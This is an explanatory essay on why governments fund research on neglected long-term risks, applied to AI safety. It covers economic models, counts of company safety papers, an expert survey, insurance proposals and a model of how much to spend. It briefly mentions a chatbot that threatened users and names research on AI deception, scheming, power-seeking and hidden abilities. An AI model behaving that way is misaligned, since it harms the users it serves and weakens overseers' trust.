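# Public funding of research on neglected long-term risks and its relation to regulation

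## Why governments fund research on risks that firms leave unstudied

Governments fund research on long-term dangers that private firms have little reason to study. A risk is neglected if it receives much less study than its expected harm would justify. Many neglected risks are also long-horizon risks, whose harm, or proof of it, may come many years after the decisions that cause it. Pollutants that build up in the atmosphere have posed risks of this kind, and many researchers think that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) does too. Governments can respond with research funding, binding regulation (legal duties that a public authority or a court can enforce), or both.

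Research that would protect everyone may not be worth the cost to any single firm. If a timber coating slowly leaked a solvent into groundwater, a manufacturer could pay chemists to find out whether the solvent was dangerous. The answer would protect the manufacturer, its competitors and everyone who drinks from a well, but the manufacturer could not charge the others for it.

Economists call such a finding a public good because others can use it without paying and without using it up. The protection that strangers receive is an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the transaction that produces it. The pollution is also an externality, but a harmful one. The manufacturer has a weak incentive to study the damage because it neither pays for most of it nor receives most of the benefit of learning about it.

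Two economists at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, gave the argument its modern form. One of them, Richard Nelson, published "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research" in 1959. He reasoned that a firm spends on research until the last dollar brings in just one dollar of its own profit. If other people also gain from the research, that last dollar is worth more than a dollar to society, so society would benefit from more research. Nelson also thought that long delays and high risks would deter firms, especially those with few product lines, because a company with many is more likely to find a use for an unexpected result. In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, Nelson (2006) stood by most of this but had come to think that "market failure" explains too little, since universities and public laboratories have their own ways of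 working and did not arise merely to fill gaps left by markets.

Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, gave three reasons to expect too little research from a free market. First, research is risky because nobody can predict what a project will yield, and a firm cannot insure itself against failure, because a researcher with a guaranteed payout has less reason to succeed. Second, knowledge is hard to own. Using it tends to reveal it, and selling it is difficult because buyers cannot judge what information is worth until they have it, and by then they have no need to pay. According to the National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999), even a failed sale shows the would-be buyer that there was something worth finding. Third, a study costs the same whether one person uses it or a million do, and copying it costs almost nothing, so the ideal price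 of a finding is zero, but no firm can recover what it spent at that price.

Patents partly solve this problem by letting inventors charge for their inventions. Arrow imagined tests showing that a certain metal resists heat, and pointed out how hard it would be to charge everyone who benefits, including rivals who test similar metals because of the result. Warnings are even harder to sell. If the tests had shown that the metal cracks after twenty years, few people would buy a licence to avoid it, because they could simply stop using it.

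Measurements of ordinary commercial research are consistent with the theory. Bloom, Van Reenen and Williams (2019), in *A Toolkit of Policies to Promote Innovation*, cite an estimate from three decades of data on American firms that research returns about 60% a year to society and about 15% to the firm that pays for it. They also explain how competition can lead to too much research. A drug company may spend billions on a medicine barely better than a rival's, because a small advantage can win nearly the whole market. Firms can therefore do too much research on one subject and almost none on another, so a high total is little evidence that any particular risk is being studied.

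Delay discourages firms even when they could sell what they discover. Cancer drugs provide unusually good evidence of this. *Do firms underinvest in long-term research?*, by Budish, Roin and Williams, compares research on late-stage cancer, which has produced many drugs, with research on early-stage cancer, which has produced far fewer. An American cancer drug must usually be shown to lengthen lives. A trial can show this quickly in very sick patients, but it may take ten years or more in healthier ones, while the patent is running out. Early cancers might also just be harder to treat, and the American Economic Association's *Are there "missing" cancer drugs?* (2015) explains how the three economists tested this. They studied leukaemias and lymphomas, for which trials routinely use blood cell counts as an early stand-in for survival, so trials for the milder forms need not take longer. Survival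 improved for both mild and deadly blood cancers between 1973 and 2003, while for other cancers it improved mostly for the deadly ones. The economists valued the missing survival gains at tens of billions of dollars a year in the United States. Blood cancers may differ from other cancers in more than their trials, but the comparison comes much closer to isolating the effect of delay than a count of drugs could.

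### A worked example

Suppose the study of the timber coating costs $10m and would prevent $100m of harm 15 years from now. The manufacturer would bear a tenth of that harm, in lawsuits and cleaning costs.

Economists compare money spent now with harm avoided later by discounting the later sum, because money can grow in the meantime. At a yearly rate *r*, avoiding a harm *H* in *t* years is worth *H* ÷ (1 + *r*)^*t* today. A firm that can earn 10% a year elsewhere can turn $2.4m today into $10m in 15 years, so it will not pay more than $2.4m now to avoid a $10m loss then. Governments generally use lower rates for public projects, and 3% is a reasonable illustrative figure.

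| Value today of avoiding the harm | At a 10% rate | At a 3% rate |
|---|---|---|
| To one firm, which bears a tenth of it | $2.4m | $6.4m |
| To everyone together | $23.9m | $64.2m |

The $10m study is worth only $2.4m to the firm, so the firm declines to fund it. It is worth about $64m to the public, which should fund it even if it has only a one-in-six chance of working. The externality matters more than the discount rate in this case, because neither decision would change if the firm and the public swapped rates. Discounting matters more over longer periods. If the harm were more than about 24 years away, a firm using a 10% rate would refuse to fund the study even if it bore all the harm. At 3%, the study would be worth its cost for harm up to 78 years away.

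It also matters who bears the other nine-tenths of the harm. If nine similar manufacturers bear it, all ten firms could put in $1m each and receive protection worth $2.4m each. Each would gain, but would gain more by letting the others pay. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Reasons for Public Support of Research and Development* (1998) gives this free-riding as a reason for public support of industrial research. Ten firms can sometimes solve the problem through a trade association. If the harm falls on the people who drink the water, they cannot organize in this way, because they are too many and too scattered, and some of them are not yet born. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that safety research in the frontier AI industry, which builds the most capable general-purpose models, is also held back by large upfront costs and by benefits that go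 to outsiders.

### The case against public money

The table shows what a patient and well-informed government would gain by funding this research. Critics doubt that governments are patient or well informed, and some doubt that the public-good argument holds.

Kealey and Ricketts (2020) belong to the second group. In *Innovative Economic Growth*, a brief for the free-market Cato Institute, they write that Britain and then the United States led the world in technology while their governments left civil research to the market, and that France and the German states funded research systematically but stayed poorer per head. Their explanation is that a firm cannot just read a rival's results and use them, because much scientific skill is tacit and people acquire it only by doing the work. A firm therefore does research partly to understand everyone else's. Rivals then trade what they know. In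 one survey, ten of eleven American steel companies regularly exchanged proprietary information. Kealey and Ricketts call research a "contribution good", which benefits those who contribute.

The history is weak evidence, because these countries differed in much besides their research budgets. The account of sharing is stronger, but it describes busy fields where firms expect to make money. In the contribution-good model, a researcher's main worry is that too few others will join in, which is normally the case with a neglected risk. Kealey and Ricketts themselves allow for public funding where markets fail patients with rare diseases, and for subjects such as tobacco, where the industry may not welcome the findings. The timber coating is more like tobacco than steel, because the industry may not welcome the findings there either.

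A more practical complaint is that governments choose badly. Bloom and colleagues mention Concorde, the Anglo-French supersonic airliner, as an often-cited failure. They add that officials often know less about a project's quality than firms or investors do, and that lobbying can pull money towards well-connected industries. Arrow, who wanted public funding, repeated a colleague's charge that governments avoid risky projects and centralise too much. The charge is awkward for his case, because he wanted governments involved partly for their ability to bear risk.

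Governments can be impatient too. A 3% discount rate describes how the public ought to value the study, but ministers don't have to act on it. The $10m comes out of this year's budget, while the benefit comes 15 years and three or four elections later, as prevented illnesses that nobody notices.

Public money may also pay for work that would have gone ahead anyway, which economists call crowding out. The evidence is mixed. Bloom and colleagues describe a comparison of scientists who narrowly won large grants from the US National Institutes of Health with those who narrowly missed them. The winners published only about one extra paper in five years, probably because many of the losers found money elsewhere. The effect was larger among researchers with fewer alternatives. In industry, by contrast, Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2025) found in *The intellectual spoils of war?* that a 10%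 rise in government-funded research led to a 5% to 6% rise in privately funded research. They used changes in defence spending to estimate the causal effect.

Public funding is least likely to crowd out private research when a risk is neglected, because firms are doing little work on it. A shortage of researchers is a more serious obstacle. If only a few scientists understand a subject, new money may raise their salaries or draw them away from other useful work before it produces more research, so a funder may have to pay for training first.

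On average, public research seems to have been a good investment. In *The Returns to Government R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023) studied changes in the research budgets of five US federal agencies since the Second World War and estimated returns of 140% to 210% on non-defence research. They report in *The Social Returns to Public R&D* that such returns broadly match those on private or total research, which is evidence against the idea that governments waste most of what they spend. These figures measure productivity, however, not how much harm research has prevented, and finding the right budget for a particular risk requires a separate calculation.

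### Ways of paying

Governments have many instruments for funding research. They differ mainly in who chooses the question and who loses money if the answer disappoints.

Project grants pay researchers for work they propose, usually after other experts have reviewed the proposal. They suit questions on which nobody yet knows the best approach. Bloom and colleagues note that grants, unlike tax relief, let the funder target research with wide public benefits.

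In a programme run by a director, one person has a budget and the authority to start and stop projects. The usual model is DARPA, the American defence research agency. Bloom and colleagues cite work that links the success of such agencies to flexibility and tolerance for failure. The arrangement suits problems that have a clear goal and need several lines of work to fit together.

Government laboratories employ researchers directly. They suit work that needs expensive equipment, secret information or decades of measurements, none of which a three-year grant can easily support. However, a new laboratory may attract researchers from elsewhere without adding much to the total number of researchers.

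Prizes and purchase commitments pay only for results. A prize goes to whoever meets a stated target, while a purchase commitment guarantees a buyer for a product that meets it. Charles Hitch recalled, in a comment printed with Arrow's paper, that before the Second World War the US Army Air Corps invited aircraft makers to build prototypes at their own expense and gave the winner a production contract. Such contests suit cases where a judge can test whether the goal has been met and the losers can survive the cost of trying. They would work better for developing a safer timber coating than for finding out whether the present one is dangerous.

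Public computing power means computers that a government buys or rents and lets researchers use for free or at a low price. It suits fields such as climate modelling and AI, where a university team may have ideas but lack the equipment to test them.

Tax credits let a firm subtract part of its research spending from its tax bill. Bloom and colleagues conclude that a 10% fall in the after-tax cost of research leads firms to do at least 10% more in the long run, so credits suit research that firms already have some interest in doing. A credit worth 30% of the cost would not make the coating study worthwhile for the manufacturer, which would still pay $7m for something worth $2.4m to it.

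A levy requires every firm in an industry to pay into a research fund, often in proportion to its sales. It suits risks that come from an identifiable industry, and it solves the problem of the ten manufacturers because none of them can opt out. Insurers sometimes do something similar voluntarily by spending part of their income on safety research, a practice Trout discusses.

Co-funding combines public money with money from companies or philanthropies. Arrow ended his paper by hoping that institutes with such mixed support would play a more active role. Co-funding suits subjects where a donor already has expertise or a company holds materials that researchers need, though these partners may also expect a say in what the researchers study.

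### How research can relate to regulation

The worked example greatly simplifies matters by treating the $100m of harm as gone once the study is finished, when somebody still has to act on the result. Manufacturers may change the coating voluntarily or because a law requires it. Publicly funded research can relate to such a law in several ways.

Research and regulation are complements when each makes the other work better. Suppose a law limits the amount of solvent in well water, and a public laboratory then develops a cheap test for it. The test lets inspectors enforce the limit, and the limit gives water companies a reason to buy a test they would otherwise have ignored. Inspectors should then catch more violations once the test is available, and demand for the test should be higher where the law applies. Bloom and colleagues give the real example of a carbon tax, which reduces emissions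 directly and also gives firms a reason to research cleaner technology.

Research acts as a substitute for regulation when it reduces the danger itself, so that less regulation is needed. Government-funded chemists might invent a coating that costs the same as the old one and breaks down harmlessly in a week, and manufacturers might switch to it without being required to. Cleaner water in places that have no rule would suggest that this has happened. If the water improves only in countries that have banned the old coating, the invention has complemented regulation by making the ban cheaper to obey.

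Research is a political substitute for regulation when someone funds it or calls for it instead of regulating, whether or not it reduces the danger. For example, a minister might drop a bill against the coating and announce a five-year study instead, while solvent keeps collecting in the wells. Clues to such a substitution include the timing of the two decisions and whether the people asking for the study also opposed the bill. Water samples then show whether the research has also reduced the danger.

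Finally, research informs regulation when its findings change whether a rule is made or what it requires. Researchers might discover that the solvent harms infants at a tenth of the dose that harms adults, and a legislature might respond with a stricter limit for wells that supply nurseries. An observer can check this by comparing drafts of the law from before and after the finding, since a law can cite a study that did not change its wording.

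A study funded in place of a bill might, five years later, produce a result so clear that the legislature passes a tougher law than the one it gave up. Requests for more research can also be sincere. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments dealing with AI: rules made too early may lock in measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. Honest and cynical advocates of waiting can sound the same at first, but they are easier to tell apart if they have to say in advance what finding would persuade them to accept a rule and by what date they expect to have it.

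## What AI companies study and what they leave out

The companies that build frontier AI do a good deal of safety research, and it makes up a slightly larger share of their publications than of leading universities' publications. Public money would therefore be most useful for the risks the companies don't study. Economic theory and counts of the companies' publications give some idea of which risks those are.

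### Who pays for safety when firms compete

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models an industry in which one company, the provider, rents out a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) and several competing firms build products on it. In Tsoy's example, the firms are travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with customers. The chatbot saves them money but occasionally does something harmful, such as giving bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, which damages the agency's reputation. Both the provider and the agencies can pay for extra safety training to make such accidents rarer. The provider's training makes every agency's chatbot safer, while an agency's own training helps only that agency.

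The provider moves first and decides how much safety training to do. It then bargains with each agency over a fee. Next, each agency decides how much training to add, and finally how much to sell. An agency's cost for each unit it sells is

*a* + *b* ÷ (*k* + *n*^*ρ*)^*β*

Here *n* is the number of training examples from the provider, and *k* is the number the agency adds. The cost *a* would remain even with a perfectly trained model, while *b* measures how expensive accidents are. The exponent *ρ*, between 0 and 1, reduces the provider's contribution because its examples fit the agency's business less well. The exponent *β* sets how quickly accidents fall as training grows.

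Suppose an example costs an agency *λ*, and *A* measures how much the agency's profit falls when its unit cost rises. The agency then does best by choosing

*k* = *K* − *n*^*ρ*, where *K* = (*βbA* ÷ *λ*)^(1/(1 + *β*))

or zero if the provider has already done enough. *K* is the level of safety the agency wants, and the agency buys whatever part of it the provider has not supplied.

Competition pushes *K* above the level that would suit the industry as a whole. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals. Those customers are a gain for the agency but not for the industry. This effect raises *A* by a factor of (2 + *γ*(*m* − 2)) ÷ (2 − *γ*), where *m* is the number of agencies and *γ*, between 0 and 1, measures how similar their products are. For five agencies with *γ* at 0.5, the factor is about 2.3. If *β* is 1, they aim for about one and a half times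 the safety that would maximise their joint profits. But adding still more rivals lowers *K*, because each agency then has less business to protect.

The provider has the opposite problem. Accidents cost it nothing directly, so it gains from safety only through its fees, and in bargaining it captures only a share *φ* of what each agency saves. If it charges a flat subscription, and the agencies do some training of their own, it chooses

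*n* = (*φmρλ* ÷ *λ*ₚ)^(1/(1 − *ρ*))

where *λ*ₚ is what an example costs the provider. The amount that would maximise the whole industry's profit has the same formula without *φ*, as long as the agencies would still do some training. If *φ* and *ρ* are both one half, the provider does only a quarter of the training that would be best for the industry. The agencies would gain by jointly paying it to do more, but each of them bargains alone, after the provider has made its choice.

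As long as the agencies do some training, they make up exactly what the provider leaves out, and total safety stays at *K*. This wastes money, because every agency pays separately for work that the provider could have done once. The products can become less safe when the agencies do no training and rely on the provider.

Tsoy uses the model to compare several government interventions. A minimum safety level for the finished products has no effect if the agencies already meet it. A higher minimum makes them do more on safety and never leads the provider to do less. A minimum for the provider's model makes the provider do more, but the agencies cut back in response, so the products become safer only if the minimum exceeds what the agencies wanted anyway. Fines for accidents raise *b*, and therefore *K*. These measures need no subsidy, but they reduce profits, and strict enough rules would make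 the agencies give up the chatbot or drive the provider out of business. In an earlier model by Laufer and colleagues, weak rules could reduce safety, but Tsoy does not find this effect.

Subsidies raise both safety and profits, at a cost to the taxpayer. Who should receive them depends on whether the agencies do their own training. If they do, a subsidy to the provider mostly replaces the agencies' spending, which is the crowding out that critics of public research fear, and only a subsidy to the agencies makes the products safer. If they do none, the money should go to the provider. Tsoy suggests that the government could recover part of a provider subsidy by taxing the companies that gain from it. Making the provider share the agencies' existing liability for accidents would achieve nothing, because the provider would pass the cost back through higher fees.

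Tsoy assumes that regulators enforce their rules perfectly and that the agencies are all alike. The model's biggest limitation is that it also leaves out catastrophic risks. In the model, firms benefit from safety because accidents with their products hurt them. If the harm would fall mainly on strangers, or would come many years from now, *b* is close to zero for the firms, and the formula gives a *K* close to zero. Companies thus have good reason to fix a chatbot that insults customers, but much less reason to study dangers that would do them little harm.

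### What the companies publish

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) identified 80 papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, published between January 2022 and July 2024, that report technical work on preventing large-scale accidents and misuse. It sorted the papers into 11 areas and considered whether research in each area would improve a company's reputation, help it deal with regulation, or make its products more useful.

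| Area of research | Papers | Main commercial incentives |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback: training AI on people's judgements of its answers | 31 | Makes chatbots more helpful and less offensive |
| Mechanistic interpretability: working out what happens inside a model | 19 | Attracts technical staff and may lead to better models |
| Robustness: keeping AI reliable in unusual situations or under attack | 10 | Opens up high-stakes uses |
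| Safety evaluations: testing for dangerous abilities or tendencies | 9 | Helps satisfy regulators and reassure customers |
| Power-seeking: measuring and curbing attempts to gain resources or control | 3 | Weak, since curbs may make AI less useful |
| Honesty: getting AI to report what it has learned | 3 | Makes answers more reliable |
| Safety by design: new kinds of AI that are safer from the start | 2 | Weak, since it would not improve current products |
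| Unlearning: removing dangerous knowledge | 2 | Helps with privacy law |
| Model organisms: building small, deliberately flawed AI systems to study | 1 | Weak, since results may alarm the public or invite regulation |
| Multi-agent safety: risks from AI systems interacting | 0 | Weak, since blame for failures is unclear |
| Control: limiting the damage an untrustworthy AI can do | 0 | Could allow companies to use AI they do not fully trust |

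The first four areas account for 69 of the 80 papers. Commercial incentives and concern for reputation can both encourage companies to work on safety. Researchers first developed training on human feedback as a safety technique, but it also made chatbots much better at doing what users wanted, which gave companies a strong reason to refine it. Microsoft's reputation suffered in 2023 when its Bing chatbot threatened users, which a more robust chatbot would not have done.

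Legal liability gives companies a reason to prevent accidents, but Delaney and colleagues point out that it may also discourage them from looking for dangers in their products. If a company has shown in its own laboratory that its AI can deceive people, a court may be more likely to find it negligent when the AI later deceives someone.

Delaney and colleagues expected model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design, three of the areas with few papers, to remain unattractive to companies. They expected more work on control if outsiders showed it was promising, and this has partly happened, with Google DeepMind endorsing the approach by 2025. The count of zero papers on multi-agent safety is a little too low, because the search missed some relevant DeepMind papers whose titles lacked the right keywords or whose first authors worked elsewhere.

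Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, focused more on what happens after people start using an AI product. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like) from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from six American universities and five companies (the three above plus Meta and Microsoft). They used a language model to help identify 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. They divided credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, which left 1,527 papers for the companies and 3,578 for the universities. Safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'.

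Companies and universities both wrote little about the use of AI in risky settings. Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for words connected with eight subjects, including medicine, finance, misinformation and copyright. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers matched. Companies published 8 papers on misinformation and 9 on medicine, while universities published 53 and more than 50. Companies published nearly as many papers as universities on factual and coding errors (24 against 28), although they published less than half as many overall. Customers notice errors and may leave over them, but misinformation often harms people who never used the product.

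Research was especially thin on how AI influences people's behaviour, for instance through flattery or persuasion. The companies published 6 papers on this and the universities 16. None of these papers dealt with addiction or users' relationships with chatbots, although lawsuits accused Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, of encouraging self-harm among teenagers. The universities neglected the subject about as much as the companies did, so the profit motive cannot be the whole explanation.

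Limited access to data is probably another reason for these gaps in research. Companies can see what users ask, how the AI replies and what goes wrong, while outside researchers rely on press reports and a few public collections of chats. Strauss and colleagues note that companies have little reason to share records that could reveal bias or manipulation and end up in court. They propose giving vetted researchers and auditors access to such data, with legal protection for those who take part. A grant cannot buy data that a company refuses to release, so a rule requiring access may have to come before more funding for this kind of research.

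These figures are approximate, because a keyword search misses papers that use other words and the percentages are shares of all generative AI papers, including many unrelated to safety. Strauss and colleagues also partly blame a preoccupation with existential risk for the neglect of everyday harms, while Delaney and colleagues worry about gaps in research on large-scale risks. Both complaints may be justified, because the companies publish mainly on how a single model behaves in the laboratory, which leaves out how AI systems affect one another and how they affect people who use them for months.

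Neither count includes research that companies keep secret. Delaney and colleagues suspect there is quite a lot of it, especially on robustness, where publishing a defence may help attackers get round it. Companies may also want to keep useful results from competitors. Strauss and colleagues found signs that public output fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. Companies probably know more than the counts suggest, and their secret research can make their own products safer. But it does not help their competitors, and outsiders cannot check it. Public funders may also unknowingly pay for work that a company has already done.

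### What researchers would fund

An area may have few papers because it is unpromising. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which areas deserve more money. They invited 515 researchers, and 53 took part between December 2024 and March 2025. Of those who described their background, about half worked in universities and most of the others in industry or non-profit organisations. Only one worked mainly in government.

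The researchers chose areas they knew from a list of 105 and rated their agreement with two statements about each, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statement on importance was that solving the area's main problems and using the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or doing more than $10bn of economic damage. The statement on tractability was that an extra $10m over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to get a score out of 25. The table shows the five highest-scoring areas and four others.

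| Area | Importance | Tractability | Score | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.3 | 3–4 |
| Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.2 | 3 |
| Testing for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.2 | 4 |
| Monitoring AI agents, which act with little supervision | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.7 | 9 |
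| Testing for hacking ability | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.1 | 4 |
| Detecting hidden abilities | 4.38 | 4.25 | 18.6 | 16 |
| Security of interacting AI systems | 4.57 | 4.00 | 18.3 | 6–7 |
| Securing the supply chain for AI | 4.57 | 3.00 | 13.7 | 6–7 |
| Controlling access to AI systems | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.1 | 4 |

The exact order means little, since one more respondent could have changed the winner. The results for monitoring agents and detecting hidden abilities are somewhat more reliable because more people rated them. Overall, the researchers favoured practical testing and monitoring over theory. They also thought that several kinds of security work were very important but that $10m would achieve little in them. For this work, O'Brien and colleagues suggest larger programmes lasting two to five years.

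All but one of the 53 respondents gave at least one area an average of 4 or more for both importance and tractability, meaning they thought $10m could do some good there. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because most of the people invited had written leading papers in the listed areas, and the instructions encouraged them to rate the areas they knew best. Few researchers would say that their own field is unimportant or has no use for $10m. Trout cites a separate survey in which 70% of machine-learning researchers wanted society to give AI safety research more priority. Fewer of them chose "much more" when the examples included everyday problems such as biased decisions, which Trout takes as a sign that catastrophic risks are more neglected.

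Multi-agent safety is the clearest case of neglect in these studies. Delaney and colleagues found no company papers mainly about it and saw weak incentives for companies to write any. Yet every part of it that the survey covered ranked in the top 30 of 105 areas. The same think tank, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, produced both studies, but the researchers who gave the ratings came from many places.

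Companies already do some testing for dangerous abilities and have reasons to do more, so the argument for publicly funding these tests is independence. Delaney and colleagues note that a company can design a test that looks rigorous but is easy to pass, and that an outside tester the company pays may be tempted to do the same. O'Brien and colleagues add that developers may want to understate what their models can do to meet regulatory standards.

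Philanthropists already fund some of the neglected work. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, awarded $25m in grants to measure how well AI agents perform realistic tasks, and in 2025 planned to spend $40m on 21 research topics, including whether models can hide dangerous behaviour. Donors also supported Redwood Research, the non-profit laboratory that developed AI control, before Google DeepMind endorsed the idea. Outside funders can therefore start a line of research that companies later take up. Even so, O'Brien and colleagues judged in 2025 that research on dangerous abilities was underfunded relative to its importance. A field that relies on a few donors is also vulnerable if one loses interest.

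### Research with distant payoffs

The survey's two-year limit put slow research, such as safety by design, at a disadvantage. Budish and colleagues still provide the best measurements of how companies treat slow research. They found that drug companies tend to avoid long cancer trials.

Budish and colleagues give two possible reasons for this. Companies may care too little about distant profits, and the fixed length of a patent would deter even a perfectly patient company from long projects. They consider three remedies: accepting early signs of success instead of survival data, subsidising long projects, and changing the design of patents.

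*Research Priorities and Resource Allocation in the Investigation of New Drugs* presents its results as contradicting an earlier finding that drug companies avoid conditions that patients survive for a long time. It reports that companies mainly sponsor trials for breast, lung, prostate and bowel cancer, and patients with some of these cancers do survive for a long time. But these cancers are also very common, and the prospect of large sales may make up for a long wait.

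It is harder to say how much of this applies to AI. The patent problem probably matters less, because AI companies do not depend on patents as drug companies do. Impatience may matter more, since Trout describes AI start-ups that spend money quickly and must keep increasing their revenue to satisfy investors, which leaves little room for research that might bring returns in ten years. Accepting early signs also has a rough counterpart in AI. If researchers could predict dangerous abilities from tests on smaller models, developers could find out whether a safeguard was needed before the dangerous models existed. Research on such predictions ranked highest in the expert survey, though it received very few ratings.

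### Making companies pay through insurance

Trout suggests that compulsory insurance could make AI companies pay for some of the research that none of them wants to fund alone. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance start-up, which did not pay for the study.

Trout argues that a company has little reason to insure itself against a disaster that would bankrupt it many times over, because it can lose no more than it owns. If the law required insurance, the company would pay for the risk every year, and a safer company could pay less. Trout thinks the requirement would help most with rare catastrophes that hurt outsiders. Companies already have a reason to fix ordinary faults that hurt customers, because they want to keep those customers.

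Insurers would also have a reason to do research. When one AI company discovers a better safeguard, its rivals can copy it. An insurer that covers all of them benefits from the copying, because it then pays fewer claims. Trout would therefore like one specialised insurer, preferably a mutual owned by its customers, to cover the leading AI companies. If the government required the companies to join, it would in effect be forcing them into a joint venture in safety research. The result would resemble an industry levy, except that the insurer would choose the projects and would lose money if it chose badly. Trout would limit the requirement to catastrophic risks and would not let a company meet it through an insurer that it alone owns.

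There are precedents. American car insurers jointly fund an institute that rates how well vehicles protect people in crashes. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, American nuclear operators set up an organisation to inspect plants and share lessons, and their mutual insurer now requires them to belong to it. But at the time of the accident, the operators already had liability insurance from a conventional insurer. Trout concedes that sceptics have a point here, but argues that the case may show the advantage of mutuals. Trout also accepts that insurers seldom cooperate as well as the car insurers have.

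Insurance would not deal with every neglected risk. Companies cannot insure themselves against harm they cause on purpose, and Trout does not expect insurance to reduce deliberate attacks or misuse. Insurers also have no reason to pay for speculative new ways of building AI that are unrelated to the products they cover. Trout expects them to support work on controlling untrustworthy AI agents, testing for dangerous abilities and possibly mechanistic interpretability, but regards public grants as essential for more exploratory research. Safety by design, the subject of 2 of the 80 company papers, is mostly exploratory. Delaney and colleagues note that the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has committed £59m to one version of it, which aims to prove mathematically that an AI system's risk stays below a set limit.

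## How much public spending the risks could justify

Whether £59m is a large or small amount to commit to one approach to AI safety depends on how much harm the research could prevent. When governments make similar decisions about crash barriers and air pollution, they often put a price on small changes in people's chance of dying. Economists have recently applied the same method to AI.

### The price of a small risk

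Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $10m, and on average one fewer of them would die. Economists call the $10m the value of a statistical life. It measures what people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of dying, not what anyone would accept in exchange for certain death.

Economists estimate the value of a statistical life by asking people what they would pay for safety, or by observing how much they spend on smoke alarms and bicycle helmets and how much extra they earn in dangerous jobs. American agencies rely mainly on wage evidence, according to Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), as last updated, gives $14.2m for 2025,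 up from $9.1m for 2012. Studies of AI risk often use a round $10m.

The United States produces about $90,000 of goods and services per person each year, so spending 1% of that on reducing a risk for ten years would cost about $9,000 per person. If preventing one death is valued at $10m, the programme breaks even when it cuts each person's risk of death by about 0.09 percentage points ($9,000 ÷ $10m), or 1 in 1,100. Discounting at 3% raises the break-even point to about 0.1 points, because the costs come before the benefit. Using $14.2m instead of $10m, without discounting, lowers it to about 0.06 points.

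If AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone, the programme has to remove about an eleventh of the danger to be worth its cost. If the chance is 5%, removing a fiftieth is enough. If it is 0.05%, the programme would not be worth its cost even if it removed all of the danger.

### Jones's model

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones develops this reasoning into a model. He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of a year's output to limit a disease that threatened to kill about 0.3% of them. Many experts think AI is at least as dangerous as Covid was. Jones claims only that people will pay a lot to avoid such risks, not that 4% was the right amount to give up for Covid.

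In the model, people have an income *y*, spend *x* of it on reducing the risk from AI, and consume the rest. After *T* years, AI kills everyone with probability *δ*(*x*), which falls as spending rises. People choose *x* to maximise

*u*(*y* − *x*) + (1 − *δ*(*x*))*βV*

Here *u* is the satisfaction they get from consuming now, *V* is the value of the rest of their lives, and *β* discounts it because it comes later. They should keep spending until the last dollar costs them as much in lost consumption as it gains them in safety. If *s* is the share of income they spend, this happens when

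*s* ÷ (1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *v*

The term *η* is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and *v* is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. An average American consumes about $56,000 a year, so a life valued at $10m is worth about 180 years of consumption. With *η* at 0.01 and *δ* at 1%, which Jones considers cautious, the right-hand side is 1.8%.

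The risk also needs a formula, since *η* and *δ* both change as people spend more. In the full model it is

*δ*(*x*) = (1 − *φ*)*δ*₀ + *φδ*₀*e*^(−*αx*)

where *δ*₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, *φ* is the share of it that money could ever remove, and *α* measures how quickly money removes it. In the baseline case, *δ*₀ is 1% over ten years and *φ* is one half. An entire year's national output would remove half of the removable part, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%. A second year's output would remove half of what was left.

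The table gives the share of output that the model recommends spending each year. Each row after the baseline changes one assumption.

| Assumption | Recommended share of output |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's output removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's output removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
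| Life valued at $5m | 8.3% |
| Life valued at $15m | 20.2% |
| Danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2% |
| People also value a future generation as large as the present one | 29.5% |

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with assumptions drawn at random, including risks between 0% and 2%. Recommended spending averaged 8.1% of output and was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, puts 1% of output at more than $310bn a year. Recommended spending was zero in a third of the runs, because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it.

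These shares look too high for the assumptions behind them. In the baseline, spending an entire year's output, about $90,000 per person, lowers the risk of death by 0.25 percentage points, which is worth only $25,000 per person if a life is worth $10m. The first dollars do more good than later ones, but spending 1% of output for ten years still lowers the risk by only about 0.03 points, well below the 0.09 needed to break even.

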